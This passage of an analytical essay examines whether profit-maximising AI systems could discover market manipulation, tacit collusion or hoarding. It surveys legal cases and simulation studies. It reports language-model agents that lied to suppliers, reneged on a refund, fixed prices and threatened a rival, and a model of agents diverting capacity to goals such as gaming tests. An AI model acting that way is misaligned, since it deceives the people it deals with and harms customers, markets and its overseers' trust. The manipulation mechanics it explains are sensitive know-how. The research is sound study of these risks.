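| Barclays (alleged) | Next-day power, for a day | Swaps | An investigation, 8 months after the trades began |
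| Hunt brothers | Silver available for delivery, for months | Silver bars and futures | Trading limits, within months |
| Aluminium (alleged) | The flow of metal out of Detroit, for years | Rent, and perhaps metal holdings | Stricter release rules, after about 2 years |

The Indian and Californian cases closely fit the profit formula for linked positions because a larger cash-settled position depended on the price in a smaller market. The accused needed to move that price only until the contracts settled, so other traders had little time to respond. In September 2026, SEBI made a similar allegation against two related companies that had traded much less liquid shares, whose prices move further in response to a small order (The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026)).

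In the silver and aluminium cases, the bottleneck was the supply of physical metal, so neither depended on a short window. The Hunts held silver that others had promised to deliver, and aluminium could leave Detroit only as fast as the warehouses released it. These were also the cases that hurt manufacturers, since a company making photographic film can ignore an afternoon's price move but not a year-long wait for silver.

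The silver hoard and the aluminium queue were public knowledge while they grew, and the delay came from deciding what to do about them. The Barclays and Jane Street cases were harder to see because the alleged price movements were within the range of an ordinary day. Both came to light through people with inside knowledge. Anonymous calls to a hotline led FERC to Barclays, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Petitions District Court to Affirm Assessment of Penalties Against Barclays* (2013). SEBI began looking at Jane Street after press reports of a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret Indian strategy. If an AI system worked out such a plan by itself, there might be no colleague to report it and no lawsuit against a former employee to reveal it.

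### Which of these could a system reach by maximising profit?

The Indian pattern would be the easiest for an AI system to discover. Every step is an order on an electronic exchange, the result is known the same afternoon, and the options expired every week, so a system could try many variations. Computers probably placed most of Jane Street's orders, since the firm made more than 22,000 purchases of HDFC Bank shares alone in under two hours. SEBI said the firm's "trading systems" were designed to reverse the morning's purchases, but it did not claim that a program had devised the strategy. A system searching for the highest total profit could find the same strategy without any concept of manipulation.

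An AI system could use the Barclays pattern nearly as easily, because the index reset daily. But the pattern also required contracts to deliver power, which the system could make only if its owner let it trade physical electricity.

In both cases the organisation had to accept losses in one place for gains in another. A single AI system optimising for total profit would have no reason to avoid that trade-off. Jane Street's Indian subsidiary lost money on shares, while its Singapore affiliate made most of the profit on options. FERC noted that Barclays traders often moved their trading losses to their manager's book.

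An AI system with a narrow financial objective would count fines only as a cost. Barclays paid $105 million over trades that FERC said had earned $34.9 million. Even a system that foresaw that penalty would expect to profit from the trades if it put its chance of being caught at less than a third.

An AI system would be unlikely to learn the Hunts' silver plan by trial and error, because the plan took billions of dollars and was tried only once. The system would have to plan it in advance, and one that forecasts well might well decide against it, since the Hunts lost a fortune when households melted their silver and the exchanges changed the rules.

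The aluminium queue required no trading skill. Stored metal earns rent, so an AI system managing a warehouse company for profit could pay owners to bring metal in and then release only the required minimum. Each step looks like ordinary business. If rent alone made the plan profitable, the system could raise can makers' aluminium costs without considering the price of aluminium.

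## Do learning systems find such strategies without being told to?

Experiments can test whether a real program would discover trades like the ones in India. Researchers have put learning programs into simulated markets, scored them on profit and recorded what they did. The programs are real AI systems, although most are very simple. The markets and the people who lose money in them are simulated.

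### A trading agent with a stake in a benchmark

The closest test of a linked position uses a benchmark price, like the one that decided the payout on contracts for Houston gas. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) simulated a market for a single security worth about 100,000 price points. The benchmark was the average price of all trades, weighted by volume. Ten ordinary traders had no stake in the benchmark. An eleventh trader could hold at most 10 units of the security, but it also had an outside position that gained or lost 40 points for each point the benchmark moved.

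If one purchase raises the benchmark by 100 points, the outside position gains 4,000, so the trader still profits after overpaying by 2,500.

This first version involved no learning. The manipulator chose among five fixed rules, which shifted the price of its orders by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 points in the direction that helped its outside position. Shearer and colleagues then looked for combinations of rules in which no trader would gain by switching to another rule. In every market they tried, they found one in which the manipulator shifted its orders by 2,500 points. It could also have chosen 5,000, but larger shifts cost more, as in the profit formula for linked positions.

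*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022; final version with Wellman, 2023) added strategies that the manipulating agent learned through deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The agent did worse in the market itself but gained much more from the benchmark.

The ordinary traders in the 2019 version did slightly better than before, because the manipulator sold to them at too low a price or bought from them at too high a price. Outsiders who never traded in the market lost money because their contracts depended on the benchmark. The benchmark payout only moved money from them to the manipulator, but the combined gains from trading, including the manipulator's, fell, so the group as a whole was worse off.

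The researchers gave the agent its outside position, and the simulation had no regulator and no rival manipulator. The result therefore shows that a learning program can exploit a linked position it already has, but not that it would acquire one on its own.

### Buying, waiting and selling into the rise

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested a program that had no linked position and was given no trading strategy. The simulated market had 900 ordinary traders and one stock with a true value of 10,000. Each trader's orders depended on the true value, the recent price trend and chance. The program chose 800 times whether to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing.

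Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions and tried each one in a simulated market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists unchanged, replaced most of the others with new lists that combined parts of two of those 400, and also made random changes. After 1,500 rounds, or 15 million simulated markets, Mizuta examined the most profitable list.

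The program bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. Traders who followed trends kept buying, so the price continued to rise after the program slowed its own purchases. The program then sold at the higher price. Huberman and Stanzl's result rules out this kind of profit only if the market always reacts to trades in the same way, and trend followers violate that condition.

Mizuta then repeated the search with fixed prices, so that the program's trades could not move them. This time the program just bought the stock while it was cheap. Trading firms usually test programs this way, on past prices, and a program that learns only from past prices cannot learn that its own orders move the market. That is an obstacle to accidental manipulation, but it disappears if the program keeps learning while it trades, or if its developers train it in a simulator that includes price impact.

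The experiment shows only that a learning system can discover such a strategy. Mizuta ran the whole search once, and all 15 million markets contained the same traders making the same random choices. The winning list was therefore fitted to one particular market and might fail in any other.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* tests a program in a market where prices move both at random and in response to its trades. The program had 21 chances to trade and had to finish with no holdings, so it could profit only from its own effect on prices. When the random movements were moderate, it found profitable manipulation from a fairly small amount of data and outperformed a conventional method that started with the correct equations and had to estimate only the numbers in them. The conventional method did better when the random movements were small, and neither method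 found profitable manipulation when they were large.

That market was unusually easy to exploit by buying in small amounts and selling in large ones, because doubling the size of a trade increased its lasting effect on the price by only about seven per cent.

Evidence from a real market is scarcer. Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, worked out the conditions under which a learning algorithm would start to spoof, which means placing orders to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Data from the Nasdaq stock exchange met those conditions. This is a prediction from a model, and no algorithm traded on Nasdaq to test it.

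Social media posts can also move prices. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a trading program in a simulated market could publish posts written by a language model. It learned to make the posts more positive or negative, depending on which raised its profit.

### How Q-learning works

Most research on market misconduct by learning systems concerns tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices or profits above the competitive level without an agreement. If the product is an input such as copper or memory chips, firms in other industries overpay for it.

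These studies mostly use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation, with later profits counting for a little less than immediate ones. After each action, the program updates one cell:

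new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience, and δ is the value today of a dollar earned next period. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 100. The program earns 6, and the best estimate in its new situation is also 100. The experience is worth 6 + 0.95 × 100 = 101, so the estimate rises to 100.15.

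The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random so that it can discover better ones. These random choices become rarer over time. Nobody gives the program a theory of competition or tells it that a rival exists. But if the situation includes the rival's last price, the table can come to reflect how the rival responds.

The method is slow because each experience changes only one cell. It's also less reliable when several programs learn at once, because each program's best action depends on what the others do, and that keeps changing as they learn. Mathematicians can prove that, under certain conditions, a lone Q-learning program will find the best strategy, but they have no general proof for several programs learning together.

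### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs sell similar products. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period. It could therefore face 225 situations, and its table had 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each of 10,000 combinations of settings.

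The programs' profits averaged between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the settings, on a scale where zero is the profit under ordinary competition and 100 per cent is the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. If each firm earned $100 under competition and $150 under monopoly, a score of 80 per cent would mean $140.

High prices alone could just mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing a chance to undercut each other, so Calvano and colleagues examined their strategies. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Undercutting briefly raised a program's profit, but the later losses were larger than the gain. In the settings they studied most closely, both programs had found the best response to each other in about half the runs, and they usually came close in the others.

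Calvano and colleagues also varied δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits. A threat of punishment should not deter a program that gives later profits little weight. When they reduced δ to 0.35, the score fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. At still lower values it rose slightly, which the theory does not predict. They think lowering δ also interfered with learning.

Collusion weakened as the number of firms increased but remained substantial with three or four. The programs also colluded when their costs differed and when demand was uncertain.

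### Speculators that trade less than they could

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this question in financial markets. Two Q-learning programs had access to an asset's true value, and the other traders did not. Each program profited by buying when the price was below that value, but its purchases raised the price, which reduced the profit for both.

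For example, suppose the asset is worth $112, it trades at $100, and every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by $1. Each program could do the following:

| What the two programs do | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| Only the first holds back | 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

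Both programs gain if both hold back, but either can gain more by buying more while the other holds back. Each can observe only the price, not the other's orders, and the price also moves because of noise traders, people who trade for unrelated reasons.

The programs nevertheless earned more than competition would allow, in two ways. The first arose when noise traders moved the price little and many investors paid no attention to news about the asset. The programs learned to treat an unusual price as a sign of cheating and to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial intelligence".

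In noisier markets the programs learned no such punishment but still avoided large trades, because of what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". When bad luck gave a large trade too low a score, the program stopped using that strategy, so the score was never corrected, whereas it kept repeating a strategy that luck had scored too high until the average came down. Luck affects large trades the most, so over time the programs abandoned them, and each profited because the others were also making smaller trades.

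The other investors lose in either case, because the price stays further from what the asset is worth and trading becomes more expensive. In the example, the price stops at $106 instead of $108.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is reasonable for the noisy markets, since Calvano and colleagues also reserve the word for high prices that depend on reward and punishment, and programs that merely failed to learn would not qualify. Other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called, but its cause affects how long the loss will last, because a better program would correct the mistake and trade more.

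Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms might avoid better programs, because if one upgraded, the others would follow until nobody made much profit. This argument is less convincing than the simulations, because a firm that could be first with a better program would be giving up an immediate gain to protect its rivals.

### Programs that plan ahead

When programs hold back, the price stays too close to where it started. The same researchers have since studied programs that push a price too far. Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, that these new programs can anticipate how their actions will change the market, whereas the earlier ones only reacted to past results.

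The simulated market in this work includes trend followers, who buy because a price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who have limited ability to bet against mispricing. After good news, the planning programs bought together and drove the price above what the asset was worth. The trend followers then bought too, and the programs sold to them. Goldstein's slides describe the result as bubbles followed by crash-like reversals.

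Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that creating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once a bubble is large, each program does best by selling before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the programs have no good way to punish the one that prevented it. Even so, when trend following was strong, the programs learned to create bubbles without communicating.

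In this experiment, the programs profit from the price swing, as Hall's imaginary trader Flo did. As in Mizuta's experiment, the researchers put trend followers into the market and the programs found a way to exploit them. How much such programs could earn in a real market depends on how many traders follow trends there and how quickly others bet against a bubble.

Goldstein argues that results like these carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm behaves the same way in the laboratory and outside it. This is reasonable for an algorithm that consists of a table of numbers, but the experiment also includes the rest of the market, and real investors may change their behaviour after losing money to a program.

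### Where the effect weakens or disappears

The CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) reports that collusion between Q-learning programs depends heavily on how they are trained, and disappears when they learn independently in simulated markets. The institute, which builds software models of economic systems, states this in one sentence and gives no data, so it's hard to know how general the finding is.

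There is good reason to expect collusion to weaken when programs face rivals they did not train with. In Calvano's experiment, the two programs learned against each other until both settled. Each learned how its partner punishes a price cut and when it raises its price again. A program that learned elsewhere might not recognise the punishment, or might punish pricing that is normal for its new rival. Real competitors seldom train their programs together, although they may buy them from the same supplier.

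Dou and colleagues likewise gave all their speculators the same algorithm with the same settings. They say this similarity helps both kinds of collusion but is not strictly necessary.

Another obstacle is the time that learning takes. In a typical setting, Calvano's programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, however, and Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose slow learners because they wanted to study the end result of learning. Dou's speculators needed between 20 million and about 50 billion periods. At a thousand trades a second, 20 million periods would take under six hours, and 50 billion would take about a year and a half.

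A firm can do most of this training in a simulator before it lets the program trade. A program that learned only from real experience would never get enough attempts at a plan like buying and storing copper, because each attempt takes months.

*Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) finds that when several trading programs based on neural networks learn in the same market, they interfere with the returns that each one learns from, so they learn less well and earn lower profits. This is evidence against the idea that learning programs will reliably find the most profitable strategy. The finding is less reassuring for other investors, because the market also became less efficient and more expensive to trade in.

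### Language models that set prices

A language model is trained on text about cartels, price wars and market manipulation, so it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had such models set prices for competing firms. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues describe their study as the first to test whether language models would collude on prices without instructions to do so.

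The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. The first version of the study, in early 2024, mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran for a few hundred rounds, whereas Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands. GPT-4 is long out of date, but Fish and colleagues report the same main result in the August 2026 version, and similar results for auctions.

Small differences in the instructions had a large effect on prices. In the first version, both sets of instructions asked the model to maximise long-run profit. One set included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually means more sales. Prices were higher with the warning, although neither set mentioned coordination and a manager could have written either one innocently.

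Fish and colleagues also examined the models' explanations and found that concern about a price war was one cause of the high prices. A human manager might avoid a price cut for the same reason, but many firms could hand the decision to the same few models with much the same instructions.

### Simulated vending businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives language models the broader job of running a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In another version, several models run competing machines and can write to one another.

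In February 2026 Andon Labs reported how Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, behaved when instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund, then decided that every dollar counted and never paid it. It lied to suppliers about the prices others had offered. When it had competitors, it persuaded them to charge the same prices, and sent them to expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones to itself.

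A later test came closer to raising rivals' costs. According to Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of that model turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off supply unless the competitor charged the prices the model chose. Neither of the older models tested alongside it did this.

The Harvard Gazette described a further study that month, in which firms run by AI fixed prices and refused refunds.

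These results show that language models have chosen fraud and price-fixing when a score rewarded it, but newer models have replaced the ones tested, so there is no reliable estimate of how often current models would do the same. The phrase "whatever it takes" names no particular offence, but a model could reasonably read it as permission, and a business that gave an employee the same instruction would share the blame for what followed. Some models may also have guessed that the customers were not real, and a model that cheats in what it takes to be a game may or may not behave better in a real shop.

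### A test with several industries

Systems scored on profit have found harmful strategies by several methods, from a genetic algorithm to a language model that writes emails. The evidence is strongest for harm within a single market. Collusion raises prices for a firm's own customers, and the trading programs took money from other investors in the same asset. The benchmark experiment goes furthest beyond a single market because it harmed people who did not trade in the market, though only through a financial contract.

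None of these experiments covers several linked industries, where a system's purchases of an input could force unrelated firms to cut production. Researchers could run such a test with existing methods. It would need a simulated market for an input such as copper, with builders and carmakers that use it, sell their own products and repay loans. The system would be able to buy, store and resell copper, and would be instructed only to make a profit.

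The researchers would vary two things: whether the system needs copper for a project of its own, and whether it holds a contract that pays out when copper becomes more expensive. The market of 100 million units at $10 gives predictions to compare with the results. Suppose each unit is worth $14 to the system's project, and the contract covers 20 million units. The system pays one price for everything it buys, and can resell at $10 whatever it doesn't need. A system that maximised profit perfectly would then do the following:

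| Needs the input? | Holds the contract? | Units bought, million | Price | Other users' loss over a year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | $10 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 10 | $11 | 97.5 |
| Yes | No | 20 | $12 | 190 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | $13 | 277.5 |

The losses assume that the higher price lasts all year. The $190 million is a by-product of the project. With the contract, the system buys another 10 million units only to raise the price. Comparing the last two rows would therefore reveal manipulation even if the system had a legitimate use for the goods, without asking it why it bought them. Doubling the contract should double the extra purchases.

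The plan counts as a discovery only if the researchers didn't include it in a menu of actions beforehand. The builders and carmakers should be able to respond by finding substitutes, hedging or going bankrupt, because their responses determine how much of the loss is waste and how much is a transfer. The researchers should repeat the test with new random events each time, so that the system can't memorise one market as Mizuta's program did. They should also compare a system that learns by trial and error with a language model that can work out the plan on its first attempt, since a real system would get few chances to practise on the world's copper supply.

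## Would one system acting in every market do more harm than many separate ones?

Suppose the imaginary copper fund has two trading desks. One would buy copper and expects to lose $20 million on it, and the other holds the contract that would gain $40 million. If the fund pays each trader according to their own desk's profit, the copper trader will refuse to buy.

People can overcome this obstacle, as the Indian and Californian cases suggest, but they have to agree on who will take the loss. Someone may object, and their messages can end up as evidence. A single system optimising total profit across its markets does not need such an agreement.

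A single system acting in every market may also notice more links between them. Among 50 markets there are 2,450 ways in which buying in one could move the price in another (50 × 49). A trader who covers one market is well placed to spot only the 98 that begin or end there. These are only possible links, and even a real one may not be profitable. Schneider and Lillo, for example, found imbalances between government bonds that were too small to cover the cost of trading on them. A system that tests all 2,450 links on noisy data will also find about 120 by pure chance if it accepts a one-in-20 risk of error on each test.

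More capital helps too. In the profit formula for linked positions, doubling the contract's size quadruples the maximum profit. A system with more cash can also hold its position through a temporary fall in price that would force a smaller system to sell.

### One contract, ten owners

In the market of 100 million units at $10, one system with a contract on 20 million units buys 20 million and raises the price to $12. Suppose instead that ten systems with different owners split that contract equally. When one of them buys, all ten contracts gain value, but only the buyer pays for the goods, so each system does better if the others do the buying. If they all buy gradually over the same period and can resell at $10, together they buy only 3.6 million units and raise the price by 36 cents.

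The opposite happens when the systems need the goods. Suppose each unit is worth $14 to a data-centre project. As before, a single buyer stops at 20 million units to keep its own price down. Ten competing buyers each ignore how their purchases raise the price for the other nine, so together they buy 36.4 million.

| Number of systems | Price if they share the contract | Users' loss, $ million | Price if they need the goods | Users' loss, $ million |
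|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.00 | 190 | $12.00 | 190 |
| 2 | $11.33 | 129 | $12.67 | 249 |
| 10 | $10.36 | 36 | $13.64 | 331 |

(With n systems, total purchases are 40 ÷ (n + 1) million units in the contract case and 40n ÷ (n + 1) million in the data-centre case. The losses assume that the price stays up for a year.)

A single controller therefore does more harm than separate ones when raising the price is how they profit, and less harm when the price rise is a by-product. The $331 million loss is mostly a transfer to sellers, and the ten buyers put the goods to uses worth more than the price. In the case with the $36 million loss, the goods only sit in storage and produce nothing useful.

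Splitting the contract protects users less if the ten systems learn to act together, as some programs have done in experiments on tacit collusion.

### When the owner also owns the users

The calculations so far assume that the system's owner has no stake in the builders and carmakers who pay more. An owner with holdings in many industries would bear part of their loss. If the plan earns $20 million and costs users $190 million, an owner who holds more than about 10.5 per cent of those users (20 ÷ 190) loses money overall.

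But the system could scale the plan down. Suppose its owner holds a 10.5 per cent stake in the users, and the system buys 10 million units instead of 20 million. The contract pays $20 million, the system loses $5 million on the goods, and the owner's stake loses $10.3 million. That still leaves a profit of $4.7 million.

To find the stake that would stop the system altogether, consider the first small purchase, on which the system loses almost nothing. Each cent on the price earns the contract $200,000 and costs users about $1 million. Even this purchase stops paying once the owner holds 20 per cent of the users. The general rule is:

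stake that stops the system = units covered by the contract ÷ units the users buy

A contract twice as large would therefore require a stake of 40 per cent.

The users may also pass some of the cost on to their customers. If they pass on half, their owners lose $95 million, and the break-even stake for the full plan rises to about 21 per cent. If they pass on 90 per cent, their owners lose $19 million, and even someone who owned all the users would make a $1 million profit from the plan.

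The rest of the loss doesn't reduce the value of any portfolio. It falls on people such as families who pay more for a car and workers who lose their jobs when a carmaker cuts production.

Owning the sellers weakens the restraint further. Of the $190 million that users lose, $180 million goes to the sellers as higher payments. An investor who owns the same share of the mines as of the copper users gets most of the loss back, and bears only that share of the $10 million in lost use. Broad ownership therefore discourages waste much more than it discourages moving money between industries.

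Few investors own enough for the restraint to matter much. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest in the world, owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold larger stakes in many American companies, but they hold them for clients and earn a small fee. At a fee of 0.2 per cent a year, a $20 million fall in the value of clients' shares costs the manager only $40,000 a year. A system scored on the manager's fees would therefore have much less reason for restraint than one scored on the clients' wealth.

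### What airline fares suggest

Economists have looked for signs that companies take their shareholders' other investments into account. The same few asset managers are among the largest shareholders of several American airlines. When one airline cuts its fares, it takes passengers from others in which these asset managers also hold shares, so the asset managers would gain if the airlines competed less.

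In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that fares rose on US airline routes where the competing airlines' ownership came to overlap more. They estimated that fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Shareholders might also buy into airlines because they expect fares to rise, so the economists looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, Barclays Global Investors. That deal changed the overlap by different amounts on different routes, for reasons unrelated to air travel, and they again found higher fares where the overlap grew more.

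Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the link between fares and the measure of overlap, which combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on the route, came from the passenger shares and not from ownership. Passenger shares and fares affect each other, so a link between them is weak evidence that shareholders affect fares. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising only their own profits than with companies also considering their shareholders' other holdings.

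Neither answer is very reassuring about an AI system. If the airline result is right, companies do take account of their owners' other investments, and passengers pay higher fares because their losses don't reduce the owners' returns. If the critics are right, managers ignore those investments, so the restraint described by the 10.5 per cent calculation hardly operates in practice.

However, shareholders such as BlackRock can only influence the managers who set fares. A single AI system that set prices or placed orders for several companies would make those decisions itself, so both the restraint and the harm to outsiders could be stronger than in any study of shareholders.

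### A controller of many firms

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models a controller of this kind. The model covers the diversion of computing capacity, not trading. Each firm gives an AI agent some capacity, and the agent may divert part of it to a task the owner doesn't want. For example, a coding agent might put effort into passing tests without producing software that works. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity.

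The agent's objective is the firm's expected profit plus a score from the unwanted task. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to that score than the one before. Diversion also raises the chance of a shock that destroys part of everyone's income, such as a fault spreading through systems that firms share.

Market prices partly restrain the agents. When agents divert capacity from useful work to the unwanted task, firms have less use for workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion. The risk of a shock encourages diversion, because it reduces the profit an agent can expect from useful work but not its score from the unwanted task.

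A small agent takes wages and the risk of a shock as given. A controller that directs the agents of many firms can affect both. If it controls a share α of all firms, useful work is worth this much to it:

value to the controller = value to a small agent × [1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ]

- ℓ is the share of output that goes to workers
- a is the capacity in useful work
- γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful capacity rises by one per cent
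- e is the proportion by which expected income falls, because of the shock, when agents divert one more unit

The term ℓα makes diversion more attractive because useful work raises wages at all the controller's firms, while diversion keeps wages down. If workers receive 40 per cent of output, a controller of every firm counts only 60 cents of each dollar that useful work produces. The last term makes diversion less attractive because the controller's own firms would suffer in the shock. Giving one controller more firms increases diversion if ea is less than γℓ/(1 − ℓ), and reduces it if ea is greater.

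Pinter illustrates this with ℓ at 0.4, γ at 0.2 and a shock that halves income. Solving the model with those values, for three examples of how dangerous diversion is, gives:

| Chance of the shock if agents divert a tenth of capacity | Capacity that many small agents divert | Capacity that one controller of all firms diverts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 49% |
| 4.4% | 36% | 36% |
| 9.5% | 38% | 24% |

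In the first row, moving to a single controller reduces output by about five per cent. The controller's firms save on wages, but Pinter points out that this saving is only a transfer from workers. Like the investor who owned the copper users, the controller disregards people whose losses don't reduce its score.

We don't know which row is closest to reality. Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for plausible values in an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms. Their central estimates were that a shock would have a 0.5 to 2.5 per cent chance of happening if agents diverted a tenth of capacity, and that people would keep 80 to 90 per cent of their income if the shock happened. With any of these twelve sets of estimates, the wage effect is larger than the risk effect, so one controller would divert more than many small agents. With the models' more pessimistic estimates,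 the risk effect is larger, so one controller would divert less. These estimates are guesses by language models, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

### Charging for AI capacity

Pinter also uses the model to ask whether a government should charge firms for installing AI capacity. This part assumes many small agents, not a common controller. With one industry, firms install too much capacity because each ignores its effect on wages and on the common risk. With two industries, whether the government should charge firms can differ between them.

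In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and agents at device makers divert 0.25 per cent. When device makers add capacity, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful software work then pays better, so the software agents divert less. A charge on device makers discourages the investment that reduces this diversion.

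The table shows the effect of a charge equal to ten per cent of the average cost of adding a unit of capacity, if the government returns the money to households. Without the charge, the chance of the shock is about 2.07 per cent.

| Who pays | Change in the chance of the shock, percentage points | Gain to households, as a change in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software firms | −0.080 | +0.078% |
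| Device makers | +0.007 | −0.032% |
| Both | −0.073 | +0.047% |

Pinter varied how strongly the agents valued the unwanted task, and a small charge on both industries raised welfare in all 27 combinations. Setting a different rate for each industry would require precise measurements that nobody has made yet.

The model shows that a measure aimed at one industry can, through prices, change behaviour in another for the worse. It does not include speculation, so it cannot show what charge would deter a system from hoarding copper.

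### Many systems that act alike

AI systems with different owners can still make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 100 funds each use an AI system that wrongly decides to sell on one day in 20. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least 20 funds wrongly sell on the same day is about one in ten million. If all the funds use the same model and it makes the same mistake for each of them, all 100 wrongly sell together on one day in 20.

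Each system optimises its own owner's score, so these funds are not a single optimising system. Nobody planned the sale, and it may lose money for all of them. A single controller of the 100 funds could make the same mistake, but it would have a reason to sell more slowly, because its own sales would lower the price it received. Like the ten competing buyers of the same input, separate funds have much less reason to hold back.

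In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) give a mathematical version of the argument. They consider many agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies adapt for their own use, and prove that the shared model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot dilute. Their numbers are only illustrative, so the result does not show how large this risk is in practice. Testing each system separately could miss the risk, which is one reason Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call for tests of how systems behave together.

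Central bankers have given this danger more attention than the danger from a single system. Breeden warned in June 2026 that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings when markets are under stress, especially if their objectives have drifted from the ones their owners set. On this view, regulators now need to consider whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. In November Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that AI agents could withdraw deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

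### A simulated run on a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, found that using the same kind of program does not always produce the same behaviour. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors who must decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund early. When many leave, the fund has to sell assets that are hard to sell quickly, and those who stay bear the cost, so it can make sense to leave only because others are leaving. The investors were Q-learning programs in some runs and language models in others.

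Both the Q-learning programs and the language models left the fund when its investments were weak and stayed when they were strong. For investments in between, economic theory allows either everyone to stay or everyone to leave. The Q-learning programs all settled on the same cut-off and left only if the investments were worse than that. The language models formed different beliefs about what the others would do, even with identical instructions, so some left and some stayed.

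Anand and colleagues then added a risk that the investment would fail completely, which in theory should not have changed the investors' decisions. The added risk made no real difference to the language models, which worked out the average return, but the Q-learning programs began to leave even when the fund was sound.

The cause is called the hot stove effect, after the idea that someone who has burned a hand avoids the stove even when it is cold. Suppose staying pays $110 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $99, while leaving always pays $95. A program starts with the correct estimate of $99 for staying. If it gives each new result a weight of 0.15, one failure cuts that estimate to about $84. The program then leaves except when it occasionally tries staying at random, and those tries must succeed four times in a row to bring the estimate back above $95. The speculators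 in the experiments by Dou and colleagues gave up large trades for much the same reason.

With many programs, the mistake leads more and more of them to leave the fund, because each one that leaves makes staying less rewarding for the rest. No program gains from the run, and none has a linked position that pays out when the fund fails.

Language models can act together. When each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs about one another became more alike, and they switched between staying and leaving at about the point that theory predicts. This made them easier to predict, but it also means that their disagreement in the first experiment is not a dependable safeguard, because how closely they act together depends on the information they have as well as on which model is used.

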